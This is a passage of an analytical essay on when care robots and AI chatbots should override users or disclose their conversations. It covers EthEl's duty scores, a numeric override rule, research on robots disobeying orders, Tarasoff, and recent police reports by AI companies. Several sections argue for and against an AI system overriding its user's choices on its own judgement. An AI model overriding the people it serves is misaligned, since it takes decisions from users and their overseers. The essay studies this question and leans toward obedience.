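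*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes how this might look in an assisted living facility. EthEl reminds a resident to take a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, which EthEl accepts because little is at stake yet. When it returns, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the second reminder. EthEl explains why it can't accept another delay, and when he still doesn't agree, it goes to tell a nurse.

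Giving the resident time, a second chance and an explanation before telling anyone else is considerate, and better than a pillbox that sends an alert after every missed dose. But nobody asks him whether he would rather be in pain for an hour than interrupt the conversation.

### The later robot and its table

The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz later gave the robot more tasks. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running this version in simulation and on a real robot. The robot has seven duties and six possible actions, and it re-ranks the actions about ten times a second as its situation changes. Slides by the same three, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show each action's scores at one moment. The table below omits the duties concerning isolation and immobility, on which every action scored zero.

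| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind, since it has a commitment to do so and nobody is yet in danger. All the harm scores are zero, so the table doesn't show how much harm would make the robot notify someone instead. The designers score reminding as no loss of autonomy for the user, warning as a loss of one point and notifying as a loss of two.

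Under these scores, a disclosure counts as a loss of autonomy whatever the recipient does next. That is close to Feinberg's position and stricter than Dworkin's definition of paternalism. Telling a nurse gets −2, the score that the original program kept for forcing treatment on a patient, although the two scales belong to different systems and are not strictly comparable. The table has no separate duty to protect privacy, so a robot that notified a nurse would score the same as one that notified the user's whole family.

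### The skipped diuretic

Suppose a clinic sets up EthEl for the 74-year-old with heart failure. The tablet is due at 8 a.m. The clinic records that missing it could do considerable harm (2 points) after 48 hours. For simplicity, suppose also that the harm grows steadily and that EthEl notifies the clinic when it reaches 1 point.

At 8 a.m. EthEl reminds the user, who says the tablet can wait until after the bus journey. By 2 p.m. the delay has subtracted a quarter of a point, and by 8 p.m. half a point. EthEl might remind the user again that evening, and if they take the tablet, the clinic never hears about it. If they still haven't taken it by 8 the next morning, EthEl tells the clinic. This all seems sensible.

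If a more cautious nurse had entered 12 hours instead of 48, the harm would have reached 1 point at 2 p.m., and EthEl would have notified the clinic while the user was still on the bus. The user's health, reasons and plans would have been the same. Only the nurse's number would have been different, and the user might not have known what it was.

The answer also depends on which version of the principle EthEl follows. The original version protected fully autonomous refusals, so EthEl should accept this user's refusal, even the next morning, because the user understands the illness, the drug and the risk. But Anderson and Anderson state the robot's principle without that condition. Their robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Under that version, EthEl should email the clinic.

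The difference may have been an accident of summarising, but it separates soft from hard paternalism. The five entries would not help EthEl apply the original principle, because none records why the user refused. Asking about the user's reasons would matter more here than estimating the harm more precisely.

### A simple rule for overriding

The welfare view can also be put as a simple rule. An assistant should override its user if

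pB > (1 − p)L + A

p is the chance that the user is mistaken, B is the benefit of overriding them if they are, L is the loss from overriding them if they are not, and A is the harm to their autonomy in either case. "Mistaken" means mistaken by the user's own standards, as when they have a fact wrong or are acting against what they want most.

Take B = 10, L = 4 and A = 2. If p is 0.3, the expected benefit is 3, while the costs are 0.7 × 4 + 2 = 4.8, so the assistant should defer to the user. If p is 0.6, the benefit is 6 and the costs are 0.4 × 4 + 2 = 3.6, so it should override. Rearranging the rule gives the exact point at which the answer changes:

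p = (L + A) / (B + L)

In this example that is 6/14, or about 0.43. The assistant can override a user who is probably right, as long as being wrong would be costly enough. The following figures are made up, but they show how much the threshold can move:

| Situation | B | L | A | Override if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.43 |
| The same, but the help works only half the time | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
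| One diuretic skipped before a bus journey | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.86 |
| A user who may be suicidal | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.14 |

In the diuretic case, the assistant would have to be nearly certain that the user was mistaken to justify interfering. For a user who may be suicidal, a chance of about one in seven is enough, even though L and A are more than twice as large as in the diuretic case. The welfare view is attractive mainly because it can justify interfering on weak evidence when B is very large. This also makes it dangerous, because a system that often misreads people would interfere with many of them needlessly.

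The second row matters for disclosure because telling a nurse helps only if the nurse then does something useful. B therefore has to account for alerts that nobody reads and visits that don't help. Trials of pillboxes and similar tools have not always found that monitoring improves health. A deployer that assumes every alert helps will set the threshold far too low.

The rule also leaves out asking the user, which is often better than either deferring or overriding. Suppose a question would reveal whether the user was mistaken, and a mistaken user would then change course. Asking would gain the whole expected benefit, pB, and avoid both L and A, with the user's annoyance at being asked as the only drawback. With p = 0.6 in the first example, overriding is worth 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and asking is worth 6 minus the annoyance, so overriding is better only if the annoyance exceeds 3.6 points.

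This is essentially a quantitative version of Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. Asking loses most of its advantage when the user is suicidal, because they may not answer truthfully, or may do so and still not change course.

### When a robot should disobey

The rule takes p as given, but an assistant has to estimate it from what the user says and does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when such an assistant would serve its user better than one that simply followed orders.

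In the model, a person knows what they want, but the robot assisting them doesn't. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot can follow it or do something else. An action's value to the person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it. The person is "noisily rational", meaning that they usually order something good but sometimes make mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer. The probability that they order action *a* is proportional to exp(Q(*a*)/β), where Q(*a*) is the action's value to them. When β is close to zero they almost never make mistakes, and when it is very large their orders are nearly random.

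The robot uses the orders to estimate the weights, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning, and then does whatever those weights make best. Milli and colleagues compare it with an obedient robot using what they call the autonomy advantage, which is how much more value it produces on average than following the order would have. (The autonomy here is the robot's.)

If the robot's model of the person is right, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when everything it has learned, including the order itself, indicates that another action is better. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, always obeying loses some value. As the inferring robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

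People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the long run from a robot that can override them, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative. In care, the people who would benefit most from being overridden, such as those with failing memories, are also the hardest to understand, so an assistant that starts overriding them early will often be wrong about what they want.

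All of this assumes that the robot's model includes the right features. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, in simulations with ten features and ten possible actions. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed. When features were missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than the always-obedient robot.

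The diuretic shows how this can happen. Suppose the user can take the tablet now, take it this evening or skip it, and the assistant's model scores these options only by their effect on the heart, as +1, 0 and −1. Taking it now is best if the user cares about their heart, and skipping it is best if they would rather be ill. No weight on that effect makes the evening the single best choice, so the assistant would always treat "I'll take it tonight" as a mistake. Adding a feature for comfort on a bus without a toilet makes the evening an obvious choice. More or better evidence about the user's heart wouldn't fix the model, because it would still leave out the bus journey.

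Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot estimates weights by maximum likelihood, which means that after a single order it will obey if any weights could make that order best. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks each time whether its model, given that order alone, would have led it to do the same. If the model often would not have, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this version did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

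They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The mathematics therefore supports the welfare view in principle, but something close to the user-only view in practice, at least until assistants have much better models of people. Two of the model's assumptions also favour disobedience. The first is that the robot has exactly the same goals as the person, which is not true of a pillbox that an insurer has set up to cut its own costs. The second is that disobedience does not in itself harm the person, so A would be zero in the rule above.

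### Whose weights they are

Critics of this approach object that a system like EthEl only applies its designers' values by calculation. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, considers the suspicion that the designers of such systems really make the moral decisions, and compares them with the designers of a chess program. A chess programmer doesn't choose each move, but EthEl's designers also had to decide what counts as success, which the rules of chess already define for a chess programmer.

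The Andersons answer that the values come from a consensus of ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that prompts ethicists for judgements about particular cases and turns those judgements into a principle. If an ethicist gives different answers to two cases with identical scores, the program flags the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to explain the difference by adding a new consideration or using a wider scale. The Andersons think that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

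Anderson and Anderson tested the resulting principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions about reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They report that the ethicists' answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and that a majority agreed with the system on every question. The result is weaker than it sounds because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time, and about 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from. The other four ethicists agreed 95 times out of 112 (85%).

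The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson say people are less likely to want a machine to make such a sensitive decision anyway. But EthEl's principle for reporting missed medicine originally came from that same dilemma, so by Anderson and Anderson's own standard there is reason to leave at least some of EthEl's decisions to a person.

Even a complete consensus of ethicists would not settle the matter, because the people who live with the robot are not ethicists. The ACCOMPANY focus groups, for instance, wanted Louis to have time to get up and a choice of whom to call, and EthEl's five entries have no place for either. The approach does have one real advantage over a disposition left over from a language model's training, because its principles are written down. A user, a relative or a regulator can read them, trace each one back to the cases behind it and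 argue about it.

### Competence that nobody checks

Anderson and Anderson assume that EthEl's patient is "adult and competent". This is a reasonable starting point, and English law presumes the same, but it makes the welfare view harder to defend. Notifying a nurse against the wishes of a competent patient who knows the risk is hard paternalism, which is the most difficult kind to justify. Interfering is much easier to justify when the patient is not competent, but the scores were designed for competent patients.

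Many people who might use a care robot are somewhere in between. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe Sava, a humanoid robot for people with mild cognitive impairment, which they say affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. They tried it with 11 older adults and 9 family carers, who mostly saw it as good company but widely worried that it would talk down to people. Respess and colleagues think it is vital that a robot can determine when it would be responsible to dispense medicine a patient hasn't asked for. That may be so, but a diagnosis of mild impairment doesn't settle whether someone can decide about a particular tablet, and the law warns against assuming that it does.

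The same mistake can be hidden in the rule for overriding, inside p. A user may be counted as mistaken because they have forgotten what the tablet is for, because depression is distorting their judgement, or because the assistant disapproves of what they care about. Conly's argument covers only the first two cases, since in both the user is failing to get what they want. A deployer that estimates p by counting how often users go against medical advice will mix all three, and users who simply value other things will often look mistaken.

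### Whether autonomy has a price

Feinberg would reject the rule whatever numbers it used. If A is a number, some benefit is always large enough to outweigh it, so a person has authority over their own life only until the stakes are high. The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, also weighted benefits by their likelihood. It added up the pleasure each action would bring everyone affected. Anderson and colleagues moved on from this approach because it could justify violating one person's rights whenever the total came out higher. They also found that giving each duty a fixed weight could not capture how the duties relate to one another.

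A defender of the rule can reply that people regularly weigh autonomy against welfare. They accept seat belt laws and prescription requirements, and almost nobody thinks a stranger should let a confused person walk into traffic. Refusing to assign autonomy a number doesn't avoid the trade-off, because a pillbox must either send the alert or not. The defender can even write Feinberg's view into the rule by making A larger than any possible B, so the assistant never overrides anyone. Someone who finds that too strict in the suicidal case accepts that A has a limit.

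I think this reply goes too fast.

The suicidal case is persuasive mainly because depression may be driving the choice, and Feinberg never claimed that such choices deserve full protection. Even if A should be limited when the user's judgement is in doubt, it doesn't follow that A should be limited when it isn't. Under the Andersons' original principle, harm, however great, could outweigh a refusal only if the refusal was not fully autonomous. An assistant could use the same rule, weighing harms and benefits only while there is real doubt about whether the choice is the user's own.

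Someone must still decide how much doubt is enough, and a cautious deployer can nearly always find some. The rule also handles small interventions badly because it considers one decision at a time, and a loss of 2 may look trivial next to a benefit of 10. A pillbox makes that comparison every day. If it overrides the user 100 times in a year, the user is no longer the person who decides about their medicine, which is a greater loss than 100 separate small ones. Calculating A afresh each morning leaves this out, so A should rise each time the assistant steps in.

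## The view that other people's safety can require disclosure

A user who tells an assistant about a plan to attack a school is making a choice that affects other people's lives, not just their own. Mill allowed society to use power over people to prevent harm to others, and Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty gives a person no more right to attack a neighbour than a state has. So even people who want an assistant to answer only to the user usually make an exception for such threats. They disagree about how dangerous a user has to seem before anyone else hears about it, and about whether telling someone is allowed or required.

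Disclosure on these grounds is done for the sake of the potential victim, so it isn't paternalism. This removes most of the difficulties in the welfare view. Nobody has to show that the user lacks decision-making capacity, has a fact wrong or is acting against their own deeper aims. A calm, competent person who is planning a murder may be more dangerous than a confused one. The user's consent doesn't matter much either, since the victim never agreed to the risk. The case for disclosure depends on how likely and serious the attack is, whether telling someone would help to prevent it, and whether anything less intrusive would work as well.

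### The Tarasoff rulings

The best-known legal version of this view comes from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff, a young woman in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, became fixated on her after she turned down a relationship with him. He began seeing Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, and in August 1969 told him that he was going to kill a woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was.

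Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar so that doctors could commit him for observation. Officers picked him up, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist in Moore's position could have a duty to warn the intended victim. The court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the victim. A therapist could do that by warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, calling the police, or taking other reasonable steps. The duty applied when a therapist concluded, or by the standards of the profession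 should have concluded, that a patient posed a serious danger of violence to someone.

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from one another. A person who overhears a threat in a bar can legally say nothing. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court relied on an exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and held that a therapist's relationship with a patient qualified. The court accepted that therapy needs confidentiality, but Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

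Critics objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence, and that patients would stop confiding in them. The court replied that it expected reasonable professional skill, not perfect prediction. Moore had in any case predicted the violence correctly. Justice Stanley Mosk would have applied the duty only to therapists who actually foresaw an attack, not to those who should have.

California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a teenager who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he did. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. A 1985 statute then limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Some other states allow therapists to disclose but do not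 require it, while Washington's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a duty could cover foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named.

Requiring an identifiable victim ensures that the therapist has someone to warn. A specific target is also some evidence that the patient means the threat, since people who are merely angry tend to be vaguer. But the requirement is poorly suited to mass shootings, because a patient who talked about shooting people but named nobody might not have triggered the duty in California.

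### Tuberculosis and the bus

Public health authorities have long accepted a version of this view that requires neither a threat nor an identifiable victim. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so an infectious person who stops taking medicine can infect others in the same room. Incomplete treatment can also produce strains that resist the usual drugs. Many health services therefore use directly observed therapy, in which another person watches the patient take each dose. In 1993, New York City changed its health code to let the health commissioner order this supervision and detain people who would not otherwise complete treatment.

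The 74-year-old who skips a diuretic before a bus journey puts nobody else on the bus at risk. If the same person skipped a dose of medication for infectious tuberculosis, the other passengers would have a strong claim to protection, and the pillbox could justifiably alert a clinic even if the user objected. The user's competence and reasons for skipping the dose would be the same in both cases.

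The justification also varies among people with tuberculosis. Someone with a latent infection can't pass the bacteria on, so reporting their missed doses mainly serves their own health. People with the active disease often stop being infectious within weeks of starting effective treatment, although the full course takes months. Once they are no longer infectious, the danger to others comes from relapse and drug resistance, which is real but more remote. A clinic that sends the same alerts in the fifth month as in the first therefore has a weaker public-safety case for the later alerts, and may be sending them for the patient's own good without admitting it.

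Public health rules can require disclosure even when no particular victim can be identified, partly because the evidence of danger is better. A laboratory test can show that someone is infectious, but no comparable test can show whether a person who writes about violence will commit it.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that seemed to break the company's rules. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it.

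On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself, as Chiang reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

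OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for telling the police. After the shooter's name became public, the company also discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

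O'Leary said OpenAI had begun working with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing some months earlier, and had made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers no longer needed a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing all three. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the June account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use.

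The killings came about eight months after the ban, which makes it less clear that the old threshold was too high and that the new one fixes it. If the user had no definite plan in June, the reviewers may have applied the imminence test correctly and still missed a future killer. The new criteria relax what a user must have said, but they still require the risk to be imminent. Reviewers would probably have to read "imminent" quite loosely to catch someone eight months before an attack.

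There is good reason to require imminence, because if an attack is months away, there is usually time to try something gentler than calling the police, and people often change their minds. A therapist can use that time, for instance by seeing the patient more often. OpenAI banned the user instead, so nobody was watching the account and nobody outside the company knew about it. Such a ban strengthens the case for telling someone, because the company gives up its own chance to notice if things get worse.

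A report also might not have saved anyone. The police would have had to visit, judge the danger correctly and find lawful grounds to act, and Poddar's case shows that they can fail at this even when a psychologist tells them what to look for. The reviewers also had to pick out the account before the massacre, when others may have looked similar. If few of those users were dangerous, reporting all of them would have produced mostly false alarms.

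Victims' families sued OpenAI in California, and Chiang reported 30 further suits in September from school staff and students. They allege that OpenAI was negligent in not going to the police, so they are asking the courts to hold an AI company to something like the Tarasoff duty. British Columbia's premier said that OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The company then filed dozens of motions to dismiss. It argued that the cases raise questions of British Columbian law and belong in that province's courts, according to filings Weichel quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Days later the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

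### A diary that reached the sheriff

Anthropic made the opposite decision about a user in Florida. On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's monitoring passed the messages to a human review team, which told the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

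Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism. She could face up to 15 years in prison, according to International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026), and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) counted hers as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

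On the reported facts, Anthropic had good reason to worry. She had named a real building and mentioned a new weapon in her messages, and the reviewers could not visit her to find out more. If she had carried out an attack, the company would have faced the same criticism as OpenAI.

But the consequences went well beyond protecting the deputies. Moore wanted doctors to observe Poddar, whereas the Florida report led to a felony charge based on the messages themselves. The statute covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, which would normally exclude a private notebook. It may cover a message to a chatbot partly because the company's staff can read it. If so, the monitoring that detects a threat also helps to make writing it a crime, and users who think of a chatbot as private are unlikely to know this.

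### How AI companies differ from therapists

The Tarasoff court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. An AI company usually has not examined or diagnosed its users and knows little about their lives beyond what they type. Supporters of a duty for AI companies can reply that the relationship mattered because it gave the therapist knowledge of the danger and some ability to reduce it. A company may have a more complete record of what a user said than a therapist's notes would provide, and it can withdraw its service.

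Lange argues that developers are fiduciaries, which would give them a relationship with the user. But this doesn't straightforwardly support reporting, because the developer would owe loyalty to the user, not to the person who needs protecting. At most, Lange's argument allows a developer to protect third parties.

A bigger difference is that AI companies have fewer ways to respond. A therapist can ask what the patient meant, change the treatment, involve the family or arrange a hospital bed, whereas a company can change how the chatbot replies, ban the user or tell someone. Reviewers who think a ban isn't enough may therefore go straight to the police, which a therapist would often treat as a last resort.

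Therapists and companies also learn about threats in different ways. Moore heard the threat from his patient, while a company with 900 million users usually finds one only by also scanning the conversations of people who have threatened nobody. Tarasoff does not directly support such scanning, because it concerned what a therapist should do about a patient already in treatment, not whether anyone should search the public for dangerous people.

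The usual reply is that the companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules, and an employee who has read a threat is in much the same position as Moore. This is a strong argument for acting on what the company knows, but it doesn't show that a company must scan conversations in the first place. Some companies might also stop scanning if the law imposed a duty only on those that do.

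People also write about violence innocently, when they draft crime novels, play villains in games or say things in anger that they don't mean. Therapists hear some of this too, but they know the patient and can watch their face. Human reviewers can read a passage in context, and a chatbot can ask whether it belongs to a story. The answer is less useful than one about a missed tablet, because someone planning an attack can also claim to be writing a novel. Details that connect the text to real life, such as a named school or a recent gun purchase, are better evidence, though a realistic novel may contain them too.

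Finally, a police visit can itself cause harm. OpenAI has raised the risk of officers visiting people who may have broken no law, and Van Dort accepts that such visits can frighten people and escalate. Someone in a mental health crisis may be especially likely to react badly. Van Dort proposes having experts screen the reports first. Another option is to send the reports to someone other than the police, such as a crisis team or the person under threat.

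Poddar's case is a reason to consider warning people other than the police. After the officers released him, he stopped going to therapy, so the report ended his contact with the one person who had recognised the danger, while Tarasoff still knew nothing about it. Warning her might have worked better. An AI company can rarely do this, because it may not know who the intended victim is, and warning a whole town wouldn't be useful.

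These differences suggest that a company should need stronger evidence than a therapist would before it calls the police, and that it should have something to offer besides a ban when the evidence falls short. None of them shows that it should stay silent about a specific and believable threat.

### Proposals for a duty to report

AI companies currently decide most of this for themselves. Van Dort explains that the US Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' communications to the government, but makes an exception for emergencies. Canadian law similarly allows disclosure in an emergency without requiring it. OpenAI therefore broke no law in either country by keeping quiet about the June account. The rules and policies differ a good deal in what triggers them:

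| Rule or policy | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| California law on therapists | A patient makes a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim | The therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the victim |
| US Stored Communications Act | A provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury and needs disclosure without delay | The provider may disclose |
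| OpenAI, June 2025 | Reviewers find credible and imminent planning | The company tells the police |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Reviewers find a credible and imminent risk, even without a stated target, means and timing | The company tells the police |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, September 2026 | Anthropic believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property | The company may disclose |

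Anthropic's wording is the broadest because it includes property. The argument from Tarasoff gives little support for including property, since that case concerned a threat to someone's life.

Van Dort wants the law to require reports of credible and serious threats, and takes the American rules on child sexual exploitation material as a model. Providers that know of such material must report it to a national tipline, which passes the report to the police, but they don't have to search for it. Large providers that fail to report it face fines of up to $850,000. Under Van Dort's proposal, companies would send threats flagged by their systems to a similar tipline, and a body of experts would decide which ones the police should see. She notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious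 threat to life or safety.

The expert body is the best part of this proposal because it would take the decision away from a company that may be thinking about its reputation or a lawsuit, and it could apply one standard to every chatbot. The comparison with child exploitation is weaker because an abusive image is illegal in itself and a reviewer can usually recognise it without predicting anything, whereas the importance of a violent message depends on what its writer will do later. Companies that could be fined for missing a threat but not for reporting harmless fiction would also send the tipline nearly everything. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was not clearly imminent.

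Canada has so far proposed something milder. After the shooting, its government threatened to regulate chatbots if their makers couldn't show that they had proper safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. In June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The same would apply to suicidal users.

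This help is offered to the user and doesn't require the company to tell anyone else. The bill mainly requires companies to be open about how they handle notifying the police. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would make them give a new regulator their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, the number of notifications, the agencies they told and the circumstances. A public version would leave out the circumstances, and companies could also withhold confidential technical information. The regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, so a firmer standard might come later.

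British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, thinks it goes too far. In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*, he argues that companies would have to monitor every conversation to find the ones they must interrupt. He expects companies to send the police many false alarms because the duties are vague and the fines reach 3% of global revenue. The police might then see private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

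Neilson is right that vague duties and large fines encourage caution, but the bill would not fine a company merely for not calling the police. Interrupting a conversation also requires less surveillance than he suggests. A chatbot has to process a user's words to answer them, so it could stop and offer a crisis line without any employee reading the exchange. The user loses much more privacy when the company stores the conversation for review or passes it on.

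The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the government tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's implications for constitutional rights. The bill's reporting rules would be more useful if they also covered outcomes. If a company notified the police 500 times in a year, the regulator would learn the number and circumstances of the notifications, but not necessarily how many of the people reported had been dangerous or what happened when officers arrived.

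## The view that advance consent should decide

Another view is that users should decide while they are well who may learn what about them and in which circumstances. The assistant later follows this agreement, called an advance authorisation. The 74-year-old with heart failure might let the pillbox alert a nurse after three missed days but not after one. Someone with a history of depression might name a sister as the person to alert.

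Advance consent leaves the decision with the user, as Feinberg wanted, and still lets help reach people who are in no state to ask for it. Nobody has to quantify the user's autonomy, because the user has already decided how much of it to give up. But the view does little to protect other people, since a person planning an attack is unlikely to have authorised a warning.

### The Ulysses contract

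In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, in which a person tells others now to disregard what that person will say later. Under ordinary consent, by contrast, a patient who has agreed to an operation can still cancel it on the way to the operating theatre.

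The clinical version is the Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, which is a type of psychiatric advance directive. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* describes a psychiatric advance directive as a document setting out a person's wishes about psychiatric treatment in case they later become unable to decide. Many directives only supply information the patient can't give at the time, such as which drug they tolerate best. In a Ulysses contract, the patient asks the doctor to go ahead with treatment even if the patient later refuses it.

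Someone with bipolar disorder might want their advance consent to be binding because early mania can feel wonderful. By the time they are ill enough for doctors to treat them against their will, they may have emptied their savings. In a survey of British service users, reported in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, 82% of the 565 people who explained their views endorsed self-binding directives, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

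An authorisation for an assistant is much milder, since it permits a message rather than detention in a locked ward. But the message is harder to undo. Ulysses' crew could untie him after passing the Sirens, but a sister who has been told about a suicidal conversation can't forget it.

### When the user objects

Suppose the user names the sister in spring. In November the user writes about wanting to die, the assistant replies that it may contact the sister, and the user forbids it.

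There is a good case for following the spring decision. The user made it while thinking clearly, for this situation, and probably expected to object. If any objection cancels the agreement, it will fail on the only night it was meant for. But the person objecting in November is the one who will have to take the sister's call. A promise usually binds because the person who received it can insist on it, and someone who has made a promise only to themselves can release themselves from it.

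Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the problem harder with the case of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs the land away in a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask, because his values have changed and not because he is ill or confused. It is hard to see why the younger man's wishes should bind the older one for ever. Similarly, an assistant's user who wanted their daughter to know everything when they were 70 may prefer more privacy at 74.

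An agent could follow the earlier agreement only when the user has lost decision-making capacity, but psychiatry has struggled with this approach for decades. Self-binding directives are supposed to allow treatment before a crisis has fully developed, when it may be unclear whether the patient has lost capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that doctors would usually be enforcing these contracts against patients who are most likely still legally competent. Doctors who wait for clear incapacity may be too late to prevent the harm, but acting sooner means overruling a competent adult based on an old agreement.

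A chatbot is less able than a psychiatrist to judge capacity, but it can ask why the user objects. "She stole from me last month" is information the user didn't have in spring and would probably have changed the choice, whereas "She'd be better off without me" is the kind of thought the user was trying to guard against.

Another option is to let users cancel at any time but have the cancellation take effect three days later. Ordinarily the wait makes little difference, and in a crisis it keeps the agreement in force without anyone having to assess the user's state of mind. A fixed delay would be dangerous if the contact had become a threat, so users would need a quick way to replace that contact with another person or a crisis service.

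Advance consent is harder to apply to gradual cognitive decline, because the person may not recover. Someone who has come through a manic episode can say whether the treatment was welcome and rewrite the directive, which someone with advancing dementia can't do. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people formed when competent should still govern, because they express a view of how their whole life should go. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that following those wishes may harm the person who exists now, who may be content and care about different things.

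Dworkin and Dresser were arguing mainly about medical treatment, including treatment that keeps someone alive. Decisions about sending a message leave more room for compromise. Suppose a user agreed at 72 that their daughter should be told about double doses, but at 78 gets upset whenever she calls about them. The pillbox could instead alert a nurse, who quietly changes how it dispenses the tablets. This respects the purpose of the agreement and gives the user less to be upset about.

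### One missed dose, three recipients

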